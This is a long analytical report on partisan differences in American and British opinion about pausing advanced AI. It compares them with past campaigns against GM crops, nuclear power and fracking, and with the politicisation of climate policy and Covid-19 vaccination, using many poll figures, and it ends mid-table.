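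By 2026 the parties differed on how much American leadership in AI matters. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek account of POLITICO's September poll, reports that nearly half of Trump voters said the country should not let itself fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. It gives no matching figure for Harris voters.

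Respondents in 2024 had to choose between speed and security, whereas Pew's respondents could call leadership very important without giving up anything for it. Because the questions differed, Pew's 20-point gap does not mean that the parties moved 20 points apart in two years.

Beliefs about who is winning don't explain the gap either. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% to 30%), yet they cared less about leading. Only 12% of Americans thought the United States was ahead, which makes it harder to persuade the public that the country's lead gives it room to pause.

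Trump's own voters are also divided over the AI race with China. In a May 2026 POLITICO poll, 54% of Trump voters outside the MAGA movement put safe, well-regulated AI first, even if China developed AI faster. MAGA supporters were split evenly, with 42% for safety and 42% for beating China. If about 6 in 10 Trump voters belong to the movement, roughly 47% of all Trump voters put safety first. The September result is consistent with a similar division, so Trump voters' views may not have changed much over the summer.

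Republicans care more than Democrats about the AI race with China, but mentioning China may not affect their views more. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, shared international standards, presented with an objection about China, had less support than guardrails, presented with no objection. The difference was 27 points among Democrats and 28 among Republicans. Because the two policies also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning China.

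The gap between the parties was wider when the AI Policy Institute asked, in the same poll, whether the government should focus on reviewing advanced models for serious risks or on helping American companies develop AI quickly. Among Democrats, 74% chose safety reviews, compared with 62% of Republicans.

The pollster Change Research found a similar pattern among 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Most wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The parties differed clearly, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A year earlier, a majority of each party had preferred stricter rules. Republican support may have fallen since then, but the 2025 question mentioned only that American companies might become less competitive, which sounds like a smaller loss than China taking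 the lead.

### Data centres

The widest partisan gap was in Georgia, where 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more data centres for AI in a University of Georgia telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters from October (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The gaps were much narrower when YouGov, polling for The Economist, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans nationwide about construction in their own community or area.

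| Poll | Where | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Respondent's area | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | Respondent's community | 64% | 52% | 12 points |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Respondent's area | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | Georgia voters, no local area specified | 79% | 47% | 32 points |

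Annenberg's two surveys are the best evidence of change because 1,241 people took part in both. In about four months, opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, and the gap between the parties did not widen.

The wording of the question may explain part of the difference between Georgia and the country. A data centre nearby can disturb Republicans as much as Democrats, but people asked about building more data centres in general may answer more according to their views on business or the environment. Julie Durham, a Georgia Republican, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that data centres were "necessary evils" but that she didn't want to see them everywhere. Someone like her might accept more construction in the state and still object to a site down the road. But the Georgia poll covered a single state in the last weeks of an election campaign, so wording may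 not be the main reason.

Opponents of data centres in Georgia mostly mentioned the environment, life near the sites, and water and electricity use. Of the 13 possible effects of AI covered in the Annenberg surveys, the parties differed most on the environment, with 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expecting harm. The gap was 14 points on household utility costs and 9 on children's safety online. Democrats also gave environmental harm more weight than Republicans did in the AP-NORC poll. A campaign against data centres would therefore probably divide voters less if it focused on electricity bills rather than the environment.

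Opposing a nearby data centre is poor evidence of support for a pause. In Annenberg's summer survey, 60% of frequent AI users opposed local data centres, as did 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Yet only 29% of the frequent users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of the non-users. Opposition to data centres had risen by 12 points since the spring. The causes of that rise do not seem to have turned people against AI, since the share of adults expecting AI to harm the country had fallen by 2 points, a change that could be chance.

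Companies could keep building data centres during a pause in training more powerful AI models, because they need them to run the models they already sell. Someone who wants that pause might also welcome the construction jobs. In the YouGov poll, 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 52% opposed a local data centre, so at least 14% thought AI was advancing too quickly but did not oppose a local data centre.

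In that poll, the parties were closer on the pace of AI than on data centres, with 71% of Democrats also saying it was advancing too quickly. By late July the gap had grown from 5 points to 12, because the Republican figure had fallen by 10 points and the Democratic figure by only 3. The Republican fall is slightly more than chance would usually produce, given a margin of error of about 8 points for the change between two polls of that size. Trump did not reject a slowdown until September, so his statement cannot have caused the fall.

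### Trust in the government and AI companies

Democrats have overtaken Republicans in doubting that the government can regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center found that in 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in it to do so. By February 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%. More than two-thirds of the change in the gap between the parties came from Democrats losing confidence. The overall share with little or no confidence rose only from 62% to 67%.

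In 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States' ability to regulate AI, according to The Washington Times. The most likely reason for this gap is the new president. Pew Research Center (2025) studied 25 countries and found that in many of them, trust in the country's ability to regulate AI depended on people's party or their support for the governing side. In January 2026, Fox News found that 57% of MAGA supporters were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 36% of all voters.

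Confidence in companies has also become more partisan. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, the figures were 53% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats.

The Axios Harris poll of company reputations, published in May 2026, found a similar pattern. Over the previous year, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI. The Washington Times reports that Anthropic ranked 15th among 100 well-known brands, with a gap of only 1 point between the parties, even though Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. These results don't fit the newspaper's claim that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. OpenAI ranked 68th and had a 12-point gap, so attacks on OpenAI would probably divide voters by party more than attacks on Anthropic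 would.

Distrust of the government could lower support for a pause. Officials running a compulsory pause would have to decide which models it covers and when to end it, and check that companies comply. Voters who expect officials to do this badly, or to favour the president's friends, have a reason to oppose it. Trump's order against Anthropic came after the company refused to supply technology for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A Democrat could reasonably wonder how the same administration would use the power to halt a company's research.

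But distrust could also lead someone to want advanced AI stopped altogether. Guardrails depend on officials being able to tell whether a system is safe. Inspectors enforcing a ban would only have to establish whether a company was building something forbidden. People with little faith in officials' judgement might prefer the simpler rule.

The party figures seem to fit this second effect better, since the party with less confidence in the government was more supportive of halting AI in both 2024 and 2026. In 2024 that party was the Republicans, who were more supportive of a moratorium in the Jungherr experiment that June. By 2026 it was the Democrats, and Harris voters were more supportive of a pause. This does not show that distrust was the cause, because people seem to worry more about AI in general when the other party is in office. In the Sentience Institute's survey, people who distrusted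 the government more were also more likely to want AI slowed, but among people with equal trust in AI companies and the technology, they were less likely to want this.

Distrust affects answers more clearly when a question links a policy to the current administration. The table shows support for four safety policies in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll.

| Policy in the question | Democrats | Republicans | Harris voters | Trump voters |
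|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing that officials were already arranging with AI companies | 56% | 65% | 60% | 61% |
| A formal review that White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% | 68% | 64% |
| Compulsory review, in preference to voluntary review | 70% | 62% | 71% | 59% |
| Review before release, as for new drugs, in preference to light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 77% | 61% |

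Republicans were 9 points more supportive of the testing already under way, while Democrats were 12 points more supportive of drug-style review. That 21-point swing exceeds the margin of error of about 13 points. When the same people are grouped by past vote, Trump voters are only 1 point more supportive of existing testing, but the swing is still 17 points. The question format may have contributed to the swing, because the institute asked people whether they supported or opposed the first two policies but had them choose between alternatives on the others.

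Trump's name may raise Republican support further. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by ARI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, found that 77% of Republican voters supported pre-release testing when told that Trump was considering it. This is 12 points higher than in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but that poll's question included an argument against testing. ARI polled no Democrats, so its results don't show whether Trump's name would lower their support.

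Democrats' distrust of this administration has not clearly turned them against federal regulation. In the Annenberg survey that began in February, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, while 15% of each preferred the states. In May, POLITICO found more support for federal leadership among Trump voters (59%) than Harris voters (51%). If support for a pause also depends on who would run it, Trump could narrow the partisan gap by proposing one.

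### The same questions in Britain

In POLITICO's September poll, 53% of Britons would accept falling behind in AI development to put safety first, according to To Pontiki. A similar share, 51%, wanted a pause. Falling behind may seem less of a loss in Britain because American and Chinese companies already lead. There are no published party figures on this question, but Labour supporters cared most about Britain having its own AI and Green supporters cared least. An argument about the AI race could therefore divide Labour and Green supporters before it divided the left from the right.

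Data centres may be less divisive in Britain, though the evidence is indirect. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a nine-country survey in which 63% of Americans thought a data centre next door would be bad news. The share in the European countries was a third to a half as large, or roughly 21% to 32%. On AI itself, the British left looked more like the American left than the continental one. Most progressive voters in Britain and the United States (up to 57%) saw AI as harmful, while similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. This would produce a partisan gap in Britain only if the British right were less hostile to AI.

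If distrust of the government affects Britons as it seems to affect Americans, Reform and Green supporters would be less keen than Labour supporters on safety rules that Burnham's government would enforce. But they might be more willing to see advanced AI stopped.

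## Earlier campaigns to halt GM crops, nuclear power and fracking

Campaigners have asked governments to halt technologies before. European environmentalists wanted to stop genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists alter in the laboratory. American campaigners opposed new nuclear power stations. Campaigners in both Britain and the United States opposed fracking, the pumping of water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. Several governments agreed, often to a pause with conditions rather than a permanent ban.

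Republicans and Democrats have barely differed on whether GM food is safe. They differ about as much on nuclear power as on an AI pause, and they take opposite sides on fracking.

### GM crops

From October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crops or foods, although no law imposed this pause. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling GM products and tracing them from farm to shop. The EU adopted the rules in 2003 and ended the pause the next year by approving a GM sweetcorn for import. Most European farmers still grow no GM crops, because many governments and retailers remained opposed.

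Groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the campaign against GM crops. They warned of unknown effects on health, altered genes spreading to wild plants, and harm to wildlife from the weedkillers farmers would use with the crops. Seed companies and American maize exporters bore most of the cost. Shoppers lost little, since they could buy much the same food without GM ingredients.

Tony Blair's Labour government favoured GM crops but consulted the public in the summer of 2003 through GM Nation?, a national debate. According to *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a news report on the website of the campaign group GMWatch, the debate involved 600 meetings and 40,000 responses, and more than half of those who took part said GM crops should never be introduced.

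Participants in the debate chose to take part, so they did not represent the country. When it ended, its independent evaluators paid for a survey by the research company MORI. The survey found that 36% of respondents opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), while 13% supported it and 39% were undecided, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. Opponents outnumbered supporters by almost three to one but were not a majority.

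The companies' trade body went further, claiming that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the response forms, which the debate's chairman denied, according to Açık Radyo's *GM crops?*. The MORI survey supports the view that the debate attracted opponents of GM crops, but it cannot show whether anyone organised them.

Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* reports the debate's finding that the more people engaged with GM issues, the harder their attitudes became. Learning about the subject may have made people more hostile, or people who already disliked GM crops may have engaged more. The finding would matter for AI if it held there too.

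Opposition parties criticised Blair's government for moving too fast on GM crops. In 1999 the Conservative leader, William Hague, pressed Blair to delay commercial planting. In the Liberal Democrats' *GM public debate was a fig leaf* (2003), the party's rural affairs spokesman said the debate had ended before important scientific evidence was ready and should be held again. The argument was mostly between the government and its challengers rather than between left and right. In 2004 ministers approved one GM maize, but its maker withdrew it within weeks, and British farmers never grew it commercially.

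In the United States, farmers began planting GM crops widely in the late 1990s, and neither party made them a major campaign issue. Congress passed a national labelling law in 2016 with votes from both parties. In an August 2014 survey of 2,002 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* (2015), 43% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats thought GM food was generally safe to eat. That difference was not statistically significant. The gap between men (47%) and women (28%) was much larger.

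Two years later, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM food was worse for health than other food, according to Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights*. In each party, 16% cared a great deal about the issue. If 600 of the survey's 1,480 respondents supported each party, the margin of error on the 1-point gap would be about 5.5 points before weighting, so the true gap was small but not necessarily zero.

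Distrust of GM food then grew. By October 2019, 51% of adults thought it was worse for health, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020). The parties nearly matched before that rise but may not have done so afterwards.

None of these questions was about whether the government should halt GM crops. The parties can agree about a danger but disagree about what to do. Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in 2025, for example, but in 2026 they differed much more over a pause. A question about banning GM crops might also have produced a wider gap than the questions about health.

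### Nuclear power

In June 1976, Californians voted about two to one against a ballot measure to restrict nuclear power. State lawmakers had just passed a milder law, which barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a working method to dispose permanently of the most radioactive waste. The law let Diablo Canyon, which was already under construction, go ahead.

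The federal government has never opened a permanent repository for high-level nuclear waste, so a pause on new nuclear plants with a reasonable-sounding condition has lasted about half a century. An AI pause "until research proves it safe" could last as long if nobody agreed on what counted as proof.

Other states passed similar laws. Environmental groups and people living near proposed nuclear plants had asked for limits, mainly because of waste and the risk of an accident. Electricity companies and their customers would pay if the alternatives cost more. Wisconsin, Kentucky and West Virginia have since repealed their restrictions under Republican governors, and Illinois relaxed its own in 2023 under a Democrat.

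Republican politicians have mostly supported nuclear power, while many Democrats doubted it for decades. More recently, the Trump administration and members of both parties in Congress have supported expanding it, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025).

Whether the gap between the two parties' voters has narrowed depends on the survey question. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) repeats a question about federal policy. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) cover two other questions. Each pair in the table lists Republicans first.

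| Question | Earlier survey | Latest survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour more nuclear plants (Pew) | 2020: 53% and 37% | April–May 2025: 69% and 52% | 16 points, then 17 |
| Government should encourage nuclear power (Pew) | 2022: 42% and 32% | March 2026: 54% and 38% | 10 points, then 16 |
| Favour the use of nuclear energy (Gallup) | 2023: 62% of Republicans | March 2025: 74% and 46% | Wider, now 28 points |
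| Put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 2021: 32% of Democrats | March 2026: 52% and 42% | Probably narrower, now 10 points |

Only the answers to the last question suggest that the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. Support for more emphasis on nuclear power rose by 10 points among Democrats and 7 among all adults, so it must have risen less among Republicans. If the two groups were the same size, the gap fell from about 16 points to 10, but a change that small could be due to chance in a poll of ordinary size.

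Gallup's emphasis question also has a middle answer, "the same as now", which lets people avoid taking a side. The parties were only 10 points apart on that question, but when Gallup asked in the same survey about building a nuclear plant in the respondent's area, 59% of Republicans were in favour and 59% of Democrats were against. Overall, 34% of respondents were strongly opposed to a local plant and 18% were strongly in favour (Gallup, 2026).

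Pew's question about building more nuclear power plants gives the clearest evidence of what happens when party leaders stop disagreeing. Between 2020 and 2025, support rose by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between them barely changed. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when both sides hear the same message, although concern about energy prices or climate change could have had the same effect. An agreement between party leaders on AI might likewise move both parties' supporters in the same direction without bringing them closer together.

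Supporters and opponents of nuclear power now both cite the environment. When Pew asked people to explain their views in their own words, 40% of supporters called nuclear power clean or low in carbon. Among opponents, 44% mentioned safety, 14% the environment in general and 14% toxic waste. Men were 30 percentage points more likely than women to favour more nuclear plants, a much wider gap than the one between the parties.

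In Britain, Labour and Conservative governments have both backed new nuclear plants since 2008. The Greens oppose them, and the Scottish National Party's government has refused to allow new ones in Scotland. Conservative voters have usually been keener on nuclear power than Labour voters, but Labour's leaders now present it as an achievement. As energy secretary, Miliband (2026), in *While Labour brings down your bills, Reform courts the fracking industry*, praised record investment in new nuclear power as part of the government's clean energy plan.

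### Fracking

The Conservative government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England in November 2019, after fracking near Preston in Lancashire caused a series of minor earthquakes. Ministers said it would last until new evidence showed that fracking could be done safely. Residents worried about tremors, water pollution and lorry traffic, and climate campaigners objected to extracting more gas at all.

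The cost fell mainly on companies that had not yet sold any British shale gas. The British Geological Survey has since concluded that Britain probably has much less shale gas than early estimates suggested, according to Unearthed's *Reform target seats would be among those first to be fracked*. Greenpeace, which opposes fracking, publishes Unearthed.

Liz Truss lifted the fracking moratorium in September 2022, soon after becoming prime minister, although the Conservatives had promised in 2019 to keep it. The next month Labour forced a vote in Parliament on whether to set aside time for a bill to ban fracking. The government won, but dozens of Conservative MPs did not vote with it, and Truss announced her resignation the following day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within days of taking office. Conservative governments had imposed, lifted and reimposed the moratorium,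 so loyal Conservative voters had no steady party position to follow.

Public opinion on fracking hardly changed. Unearthed reports that for six years from 2019, YouGov found about 50% opposed to a British shale gas industry and 25% in favour.

The dispute is now mainly between Labour and Reform UK. Richard Tice, Reform's deputy leader, promised in 2025 to lift the fracking moratorium immediately if the party won power. Miliband responded in February 2026 by calling Reform "the political wing of the fracking industry".

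In November 2026 Burnham's government introduced the Energy Independence Bill, which would effectively ban fracking, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026). The bill would end new onshore oil and gas licences in England but still has to pass Parliament, according to the Austrian news report *London will neue Öl- und Gasfelder in der Nordsee verbieten* (news.at). If Parliament passes it, a later government that wanted fracking would need to change the law rather than just lift a moratorium.

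Reform's voters only partly share their leaders' enthusiasm for fracking, and its newer voters share it less. In a YouGov poll from August 2025, people who had voted Reform in 2024 opposed a fracking ban by a large margin and leaned slightly towards accepting new sites in their own area. People who first voted Reform after that election were more likely to oppose local fracking than support it, and Labour voters who were considering Reform leaned towards a ban. Some of Reform's local politicians also disagreed with the party's leaders. The Reform-led town council in Scarborough opposed a nearby well that would have used a similar technique.

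A poll published in May 2026 asked people whether a solar farm or fracking was the better way to produce energy locally. Reform supporters chose solar by 43% to 23%, and all voters chose it by 60% to 10%, according to DrillOrDrop's *Reform UK voters prefer solar farms to fracking sites* (2026). This suggests that Tice's support for fracking and opposition to solar farms had not won over most of the party's voters. It does not show that most of them want a fracking ban, because someone can prefer a solar farm and still think fracking should be legal.

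In the United States, Vermont banned fracking in 2012, New York announced a ban in 2014, and Maryland followed in 2017 with the support of its Republican governor, Larry Hogan. Vermont had no known gas to extract and companies were not fracking in Maryland, so those bans cost little. New York gave up more because it has large shale deposits. In neighboring Pennsylvania, where the industry is large, Democratic governors have let fracking continue.

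American voters had already split along party lines over fracking by August 2014. Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* found that Republicans favoured more fracking by 57% to 33%, while Democrats opposed it by 62% to 30%. In March 2025, Gallup found that most Republicans supported fracking, compared with at most 17% of Democrats, a gap of at least 33 points. The two polls asked different questions, so they do not show how much the gap grew.

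In 2014 Barack Obama praised natural gas as a "bridge fuel" that could replace dirtier coal, provided that companies extracted it safely, so Democratic voters were not simply following their president on fracking that year. Kamala Harris supported a fracking ban in 2019 and dropped the idea before the 2024 election, but few Democrats supported fracking in spring 2025. Other Democratic politicians opposed it throughout, so party cues could still have influenced voters, but voters took a side even though their leaders disagreed.

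### Four explanations for the partisan split

A new technology might avoid partisan conflict because voters have not yet learned what their party thinks of it. There is some evidence for this in Pew's 2014 survey, in which 68% supported fuel made from genetically engineered plants, with no difference between the parties. Pew suggested that limited familiarity might explain why so few groups disagreed.

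However, newness does not explain which of the three main cases became partisan. Most Americans had heard little about fracking before about 2010, yet the parties were on opposite sides by 2014. GM food had been on sale for about twenty years when Pew found almost no difference between the parties' views of it. New technologies may be less partisan on average, but that can change within a few years, as it did with fracking.

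The presence of an identifiable industry also fails to explain why a technology divides the parties, because all three technologies had one. Campaigners against GM crops attacked well-known seed companies by name, and Americans still did not divide by party. An industry's existing ties to one party may matter more. American oil and gas companies have long given more money to Republicans, which makes fracking easier to see as a Republican cause. The main AI networks have funded candidates in both parties, so on this measure AI is less partisan than fracking.

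Opponents of all three technologies also made environmental arguments. Opponents of GM crops warned of harm to wildlife and wild plants, but American views of GM food did not follow the usual divide over the environment. Environmental arguments may have a stronger effect when they connect a technology to an existing dispute, as they connect fracking to the dispute over fossil fuels. Data centres could connect AI to the same dispute, because Democrats worry more than Republicans about the environmental effects of data centres.

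Party leadership is the explanation that best fits how American voters divided over the three technologies. Neither party adopted opposition to GM crops, and there was no clear gap between their voters on the issue. Republican leaders backed nuclear power and fracking more consistently than Democratic leaders did, and Republican voters were more favourable to both. When Pew compared people with similar ideology, age, education and other traits, Republicans were still 23 points more likely than Democrats to favour more nuclear plants and 24 points more likely to favour more fracking, while party made no significant difference to views on GM food.

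That comparison cannot show that leaders caused the gaps. Republican voters may have favoured fracking for economic reasons and chosen leaders who agreed. Party leadership also does not explain the size of the gaps well. Democratic voters heavily opposed fracking while their leaders were divided, and the gap between the parties' voters over nuclear power remained after much of the disagreement between their leaders had ended.

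Three cases are too few to show why nuclear power and fracking are partisan issues and GM crops are not. If each proposed factor had an even chance of being present in each case, a factor with no influence would still be present for nuclear power and fracking and absent for GM crops one time in eight. With four factors to try, at least one would fit by luck about 41% of the time. Factors that nobody proposed in advance would fit just as well, such as the fact that the two partisan technologies produce energy and the other produces food.

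All three campaigns are also famous, and each won at least a temporary halt somewhere. Campaigns that failed early might show a different pattern, perhaps because party conflict stopped them.

### AI and the three earlier campaigns

The partisan divide over AI policy in the United States now looks more like the divide over nuclear power than the one over GM crops. Support for a pause differs between the parties by 14 to 17 percentage points, and support for more nuclear plants differs by 17. Democrats are more cautious on both issues, but many Republicans share their doubts.

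Fracking is the more worrying comparison for anyone who hopes to keep a pause out of party politics. Republican leaders supported fracking and Democratic leaders disagreed among themselves, but voters still split along party lines. Similarly, Trump rejects an AI slowdown, while Democratic politicians disagree about a pause. But Republican voters are much less enthusiastic about advancing AI than they were about fracking.

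| | GM crops | Nuclear power | Fracking | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for a halt | Environmental groups, some European governments | Environmental groups, local residents | Local residents, environmental groups | Researchers, campaign groups, some politicians |
| Main harms named | Health, wildlife | Accidents, radioactive waste | Tremors, water pollution, climate change | Loss of human control, extinction, job losses |
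| Who would bear the cost | Seed companies, exporting farmers | Electricity companies and their customers | Drilling companies, gas-producing areas | AI developers, people who would benefit from better models |
| Condition for ending a halt | EU: rules on labelling and tracing | California: an approved way to dispose of waste | England: evidence that fracking is safe | Usually proof of safety or stronger safeguards |
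| American parties | Neither campaigned on it | Republicans in favour, Democrats long doubtful, both now more supportive | Republicans in favour, Democrats divided | Trump against a slowdown, Democrats divided over a pause |
| British parties | Labour government in favour, opposition parties wanted delay | Labour and Conservatives in favour, Greens against | Reform in favour, Labour against, Conservatives changed position | Labour government against a superintelligence ban, some MPs from several parties for it |
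| Gap between Republicans and Democrats | 1–5 points on health and safety | 10–28 points, depending on the question | 27 points in 2014, at least 33 in 2025 | 14–17 points on a pause |
| Partisan split in the US | No | In 2014, and over local plants in 2026 | Yes | No |

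## How climate policy and Covid-19 vaccination became partisan

In 2001, most Republicans and most Democrats blamed human activity for global warming, but by 2026 most Republicans no longer did. Americans divided over Covid-19 much faster, within months of the first lockdowns. In Britain, the parties' leaders agreed on supporting climate action for much longer, and they never took opposite sides on the vaccines.

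### American opinion on climate change since 2001

Gallup asks Americans whether the past century's rise in temperature is due more to pollution from human activities or to natural changes, according to NCSE's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup*. The first two rows of the table come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, and the third comes from a Pew survey reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

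| Question | Earlier | Latest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of warming (Gallup) | 2001: Democrats 72%, Republicans 52% | March 2026: 90% and 28% | 20 points, then 62 |
| Worry a great deal about climate change (Gallup) | 2009–16 average: 49% and 15% | Average since 2017: 69% and 11% | 34 points, then 58 |
| Support more federal action on climate (Pew) | Not reported by party | March 2026: 87% and 31% | At least 51 points for a decade, now 56 |

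The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the cause of warming has more than tripled since 2001, widening by 42 points. The share of Republicans who blame human activity fell by 24 points, while the share of Democrats rose by 18. The national share has barely changed. It is now 64%, compared with about 61% in 2001 if Democrats, independents and Republicans were equally numerous then.

Some of the change may come from people switching parties. Suppose a party has 100 supporters, 52 of whom blame human activity for climate change. If 20 of those 52 leave for the other party, the share falls to 32 out of 80, or 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Gallup interviews new people each year, so researchers cannot use its figures to separate changes of opinion from changes of party.

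### Whether party leaders moved first

Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about climate change before the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser compared national surveys from before and after Bill Clinton's administration campaigned on the issue that autumn. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans grew further apart. This is good evidence that leaders divided on the issue before the public did, because the surveys were only months apart.

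Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested over a longer period whether changes in politicians' messages came before changes in public opinion. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986, and used software to count messages from politicians in news coverage. Scepticism among Republicans tended to rise after Democratic politicians appeared in the news more often.

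Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans were reacting against Democrats more than following their own leaders. In the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, they write that at least 90% of Democratic messages since the 1990s supported climate science or action. Republican messages were rarer and more mixed, and under 20% of them cast doubt on the science while George W. Bush was president.

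Their main example is Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president who released the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. The next year he featured in more than half of Fox News Channel's stories about climate change. Around the time the film came out, 75% of Republicans viewed him unfavourably.

A change in messages can come before a change in opinion without causing it. A serious attempt to pass a climate law, for instance, would put Democrats in the news and also make voters think about energy bills. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more sceptical of it. This supports their explanation, though Republicans who do paid tasks online are not typical of Republicans in general, and the effect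 may not have lasted.

The count of politicians' messages also leaves out part of what Republicans heard. Merkley and Stecula acknowledge that Fox News was far more likely than other outlets to dispute the scientific consensus, even though it seldom cited well-known sceptics. A presenter who mocks climate science tells Republican viewers where their side stands, even if no Republican politician speaks. The count may therefore understate how much Republican voters followed their own side.

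Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. News consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether conservatives doubted climate change, but it had no influence on their views of evolution. If they simply distrusted science, following the news should have mattered about equally for both. The difference suggests that they learned their climate scepticism from political debate, while their doubts about evolution had another source, most likely religion.

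Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap also found, in ten years of Gallup polls, that Democrats who were better educated, or who said they understood global warming better, were more concerned about it. Among Republicans the relationship was weaker or reversed, so the gap between the parties was widest among the people who felt best informed.

There are several objections to attributing the partisan divide to leaders. George Marshall, in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, argues that attitudes begin with cognitive biases, are shaped by experience and worldview, and then harden through group identity. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found in an experiment that Republicans were more willing to accept climate science when the proposed remedy relied on the free market instead of regulation. On this view, Republicans' dislike of the proposed remedies led them to doubt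 climate change. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal attributed much of the fall in Americans' concern about climate change after 2007 to the recession that began that year.

The recession cannot explain why the gap kept widening after the economy recovered. Dislike of regulation is a stronger rival explanation, because it would make Republicans more sceptical as climate laws became more likely, which is also when Democratic politicians talked about them most. If Republicans are mainly reacting to Democratic politicians, a Republican who proposed an AI pause could win many of them over. But if they mainly dislike regulation, they would resist a compulsory pause whoever proposed it, and some might start to doubt that AI is dangerous.

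### Britain's Climate Change Act and net zero

A Labour government introduced the Climate Change Act 2008. The Conservatives, then in opposition under David Cameron, supported it, and only a handful of MPs voted against it. The Act required the UK to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 80% below 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as the country still emits. The House of Commons approved the change without a formal vote.

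The Conservatives then withdrew their support in stages. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak kept the 2050 target but delayed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. Kemi Badenoch, who succeeded him as party leader, said in March 2025 that reaching net zero by 2050 was impossible without a serious fall in living standards. That October she promised to repeal the Act. Reform UK already opposed net zero.

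Polls in 2025 generally found that most Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green supporters favoured the 2050 target. Reform supporters were the most opposed, and Conservatives were in between. People can oppose the target without opposing clean energy. Reform supporters, for example, preferred a local solar farm to fracking in the poll published in May 2026.

It is harder to argue that leaders moved first in Britain. Conservative voters were less keen on climate policy than Labour voters before Badenoch changed her party's position, and by then the Conservatives had lost many voters to Reform. She may have been following voters she wanted back, as Downs's theory would predict. Still, for 17 years after the Act passed, no leader of either main party told supporters to oppose it. In the United States, the gap over the cause of warming tripled in 25 years.

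Near-unanimous votes in Parliament on climate policy did not bind later Conservative leaders. MPs and peers from several parties back a ban on superintelligence, but it has much less support than the Climate Change Act had, and none of the main party leaders backs it.

### Covid-19 vaccination in the United States

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings. By the autumn, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while support remained higher among Democrats.

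Pew Research Center's *Growing Share of Americans Say They Plan To Get a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) shows that the share of adults who intended to get a Covid-19 vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, then recovered to 69% by February 2021, a figure that includes people who had already had a dose. The party figures for February 2021 come from Pew Research Center, and those for September 2021 come from a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, reported by Advisory Board (2021). KFF's September 2023 poll, reported by Fox News, covered that autumn's new vaccine.

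| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
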